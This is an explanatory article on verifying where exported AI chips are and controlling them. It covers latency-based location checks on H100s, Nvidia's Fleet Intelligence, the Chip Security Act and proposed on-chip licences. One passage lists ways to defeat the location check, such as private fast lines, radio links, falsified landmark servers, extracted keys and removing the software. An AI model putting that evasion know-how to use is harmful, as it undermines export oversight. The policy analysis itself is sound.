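Nvidia's H100 contains a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon. To check the chip's location, a "landmark" server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip took. The signature shows which chip answered, and nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time.

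Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so a reply after *t* milliseconds gives:

maximum distance = 200 km × *t* / 2

If a chip replies to a server over fibre within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and the routers and the chip add delays. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, and a reply within 10 milliseconds would rule Shenzhen out. An owner can slow a reply down, but this only makes the chip look further away than it is.

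The server has to be in the right place. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would prove very little, because it places the chip only within 1,000 km, a circle that includes Shenzhen and Guangzhou. With several servers close by, the circles are smaller and the chip must be where they overlap. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two warehouses in the same city. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 32 km and back in fibre, so the server must also allow very precisely for the chip's own processing time.

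Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to defeat the check, including a fast private line. If the server operators assume that ordinary internet traffic covers 100 km per millisecond, to get smaller circles, a chip on a straight private cable could seem half as far away as it is. Using the physical limit of fibre instead prevents this but makes the circles larger. Radio signals are faster still, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that seems to be within 1,000 km could be 1,500 km away. Somebody who controls a landmark server could also falsify its measurements. Somebody who extracts a chip's key could let a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in China, although Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to open and probe thousands of chips one by one.

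The greater practical difficulty is finding out why a chip isn't responding. The check works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it misses a diversion on the way to the data centre. The server cannot distinguish between a chip in a warehouse, a broken chip and a smuggled chip on an isolated network. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent, about 4,500 of every million chips would stop responding each year for innocent reasons, or 86 a week. Somebody has to investigate all of them, or at least a sample, because smugglers will claim that their chips broke if officials routinely accept that explanation.

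Confirming a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Johor would pass every location check, and ChinaTalk's central estimate is that China rents more computing power than it has smuggled.

The check is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari, who relies on the same earlier study, gives a total of less than $1 million over several years. Even at $12.5 million a year, the servers would cost $12.50 per chip annually if they monitored a million chips.

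### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across data centres. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on each server collects readings and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The tool works with the Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only the newer two have signed proof of identity. It is therefore weakest on Hopper, the generation that Chinese vendors were openly offering in 2025.

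On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang's closed hearing in the House, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and will show their identity and location in Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. It has announced no start date, according to Voltgrid News, and no penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

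A dishonest owner can remove the tool's program from its own server, and the chips then stop reporting. Nvidia's employees, who run the service, would be the first to notice. The tool gives them better evidence than a warehouse visit does, but Nvidia would still be checking customers it wants to sell more chips to.

The Chip Security Act would make such tracking mandatory. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and Alvarez & Marsal report that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final text. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and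 the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one will probably become law.

The act would have the Commerce Department require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have some mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventories. That mechanism could be site inspections, sworn statements by companies, or signals from the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Signals are the hardest of these to evade, and CSET found in September that they were also the cheapest. If the department accepted sworn statements, a company could comply with much the same kind of document that allegedly accompanied the Earthmade servers to Kuala Lumpur.

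Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they had credible information that chips had been diverted. This duty matters because a company that receives location data every day can hardly claim later that it didn't know.

The version introduced in 2025 gave 180 days to impose the requirement. Designing a new chip takes far longer, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* noted, so only software or inspections could meet the deadline. The act does not provide for switching off a diverted chip. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that he would propose a stricter law in 2027, requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect.

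Chipmakers long disputed that tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not comment on his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, points to prototypes that already work on H100s. It also objects that the industry wants tracking proven in worldwide use before it will accept it worldwide. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips.

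Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend. But neither Google, in its data centres, nor Nvidia's willing customers want to deceive the software, and nobody has yet published a test of it against an owner who does.

### Functions that need new silicon

A government may want to know how much a chip has computed, or to stop the chip from running. Ansari grades 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and finds that most of those in use today are administrative, such as cloud billing records and export licences. The functions that would do most to replace human checks are the least developed.

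A signed usage record would certify how many operations a chip had performed, so that a regulator would not have to trust figures from a customer or cloud provider. The H100 already contains counters for its operations, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and an owner can access them through the firmware. A more secure design puts a second processor between the chip and the outside world, in an enclosure that erases its keys if somebody breaks in. That processor would have to handle everything that enters and leaves the chip, and nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

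A more ambitious record would show which training run the chip had worked on. The chip would store fingerprints of the model at intervals, and inspectors would later repeat parts of the training to check whether the results matched the fingerprints. Researchers are still developing the protocols for this.

A chip with an expiring licence would work at full speed only while it held a valid certificate, signed and periodically renewed by an authority. One proposal would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its performance. Another would spread thousands of security blocks across the chip, each of which would check the licence and shut down part of the circuit if it had expired. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against attacks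 on the chip's power supply. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by paying, but those locks do not have to withstand attacks by a state with a laboratory.

A limit on connecting chips would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of approved chips. Small groups could still answer users' requests, but assembling thousands of chips for a large training run would be hard. Ansari rates limits built into the chip itself as speculative. Such limits are also becoming less useful, because start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines in different continents over ordinary internet connections.

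Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the more advanced functions. It would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A programme started now would therefore have wide effect between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

| Mechanism | Stage of development | People who remain |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by software | Near-term | Firmware engineers, operators of the landmark servers, clerks who record where each chip belongs, officials who follow up a silent chip |
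| Signed usage record | Needs research and development | Designers of the counter, fab staff who build it in, holders of the signing keys, analysts who interpret the totals |
| Expiring licence | Needs research and development to withstand determined attack | Designers, fab staff, key holders, officials who renew or refuse licences, inspectors who look for tampering |
| Limit on connecting chips | Speculative inside the chip | Designers, fab staff, officials who approve each group, inspectors who look for rewired clusters |

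### Fewer people with more power

Supporters of these mechanisms can fairly say that sales targets do not affect a chip's signed reply. The reply arrives even if the data centre's manager is dishonest, and it costs the same for a small reseller as for a large cloud company. This removes much of the difficulty staff have in seeing a violation and the government has in telling whether they saw it.

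The objection is that the mechanism still relies on trustworthy people, but on a smaller group, each of whom could do far more damage. Suppose that 5,000 employees of chip sellers could each let 2,000 chips through to a forbidden buyer, and that one in 1,000 of them does so each year. The loss is 10,000 chips a year. Now suppose that expiring licences make all of those employees harmless, but that any of 20 key holders could unlock a million chips. If each key holder has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so each year, the average loss is 2,000 chips a year.

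That is a clear improvement, but it has two weaknesses. The average hides a 2 per cent chance, over ten years, of losing control of the whole million at once. It also assumes that key holders are ten times as reliable as sales staff, and the advantage disappears if they are only twice as reliable. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, a million chips are worth $30 billion, so a foreign intelligence service could offer a key holder far more than a broker would offer a sales manager. (A leaked key would not move any chips by itself, but it would make smuggled ones worth buying.)

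A government can vet 20 key holders, pay them well and monitor them, which it could never do for every reseller's staff in South-East Asia. It can also require several of them to sign together. If any three of the 20 had to agree, and each had a one-in-2,000 chance of being corrupt in a given year, the chance of finding three corrupt holders would be about one in 7 million a year. This estimate assumes that the holders act independently, and it does not cover theft. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of American officials, including the commerce secretary, by using a signing key stolen from Microsoft, as far as is known without bribing any employee.

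The number of designers and fab staff is harder to limit to 20. An engineer who leaves a flaw in the licence circuit can bypass every key holder. Ansari regards such tampering during design, packaging or manufacture as the more serious threat from a state, because it affects an entire production run. The foundry engineers who now estimate transistor counts under the foundry rule would also have to guard against changes to the mechanism.

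An employee can also disable a chip's built-in check by mistake. In 2021 Nvidia sold a graphics card that slowed itself down when it detected cryptocurrency mining, so that more cards would go to gamers. Nvidia had described the protection as very strong, but within weeks it accidentally published a driver that removed the limit.

Somebody must also act on an alert. If a location check shows that 500 chips in Malaysia have stopped responding, officials still have to open an investigation, ask the Malaysian police for help and stop the next sale. BIS had evidence about Megaspeed long before it listed the company. Better data might not have shortened that delay, though it would have made it harder to defend.

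With an expiring licence, a chip stops working unless officials renew the licence, whereas today a diverted chip keeps running until somebody stops it. Slow officials would therefore harm honest customers instead of helping smugglers. Those customers will complain, however, and the authority will come under pressure to renew licences automatically, without checking the chips.

### Security, distrust and old chips

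Critics argue that any such mechanism weakens the chip it is meant to control. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls on-chip governance a "government-mandated security vulnerability" at best, and at worst a way for the government to watch all AI computing. He cites as precedent the American law that requires telephone companies to make wiretaps possible. Chinese hackers who broke into those companies in 2024 got in at least partly through that access.

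Nvidia made a similar argument in August 2025, when its chief security officer wrote that back doors and "kill switches" would be a gift to hackers. He distinguished them from optional software that the customer controls. Fleet Intelligence fits that description less well now that some customers have to install it, though they can still read its code and remove it. That control makes the software acceptable to suspicious customers, but a dishonest customer could use it to defeat the check.

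The objection is strongest against the most powerful mechanisms. Ball was writing about chips that inspect the computations they perform, whereas a location check signs a random number and does not read the customer's data. A hacker who broke a location check could learn or falsify where some chips are, while one who broke a licensing system could shut down data centres, including American ones if the same chips were sold at home. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the Chip Security Act requires the commerce secretary to ensure that the required mechanisms create no exploitable weakness, and leaves stronger functions, such as slowing a chip down, to a later study. But the draft did not specify what should happen if users faked the signals.

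Foreign buyers may distrust the chips even if engineers find no weakness. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to be legal to sell in China. The regulator cited calls in Congress for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its complaint was not a neutral security finding. Still, an Indian or Brazilian ministry could raise the same concern in good faith, particularly about a chip that officials in Washington could disable.

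Most of these buyers have no equally good alternative today. A government that needs thousands of advanced chips will probably accept a location check, since it loses little by proving that the chips are where it said they would be. It has much more reason to refuse an expiring licence, which would give another country a permanent hold over its data centres. Some proposals would have several governments approve a shutdown together, but Ansari finds that nobody has worked out a detailed design. Ball adds that each new restriction gives other countries another reason to build their own chips, which will not contain any American mechanism.

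Finally, the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 have neither expiring licences nor secure usage records, and adding these functions to new chips does not change that. If every new chip had them from a given date and the world's computing power doubled every year, older chips would make up only about 6 per cent of the total four years later, but they could still do as much work as before until they wore out.

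Owners who cooperate can add a location check to many chips already in use, because chips such as the H100 have the necessary key. Nvidia or BIS could push other owners to do so by limiting sales of new chips to customers who enrol their old ones. But the owner of a smuggled chip in China has no reason to add the check, so a tracking rule passed in December 2026 will not find the chips already there. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents. Working together, those chips could finish in about a day a training run that takes 8,000 H100s 90 days, though in practice they cannot, because they are scattered among many owners.
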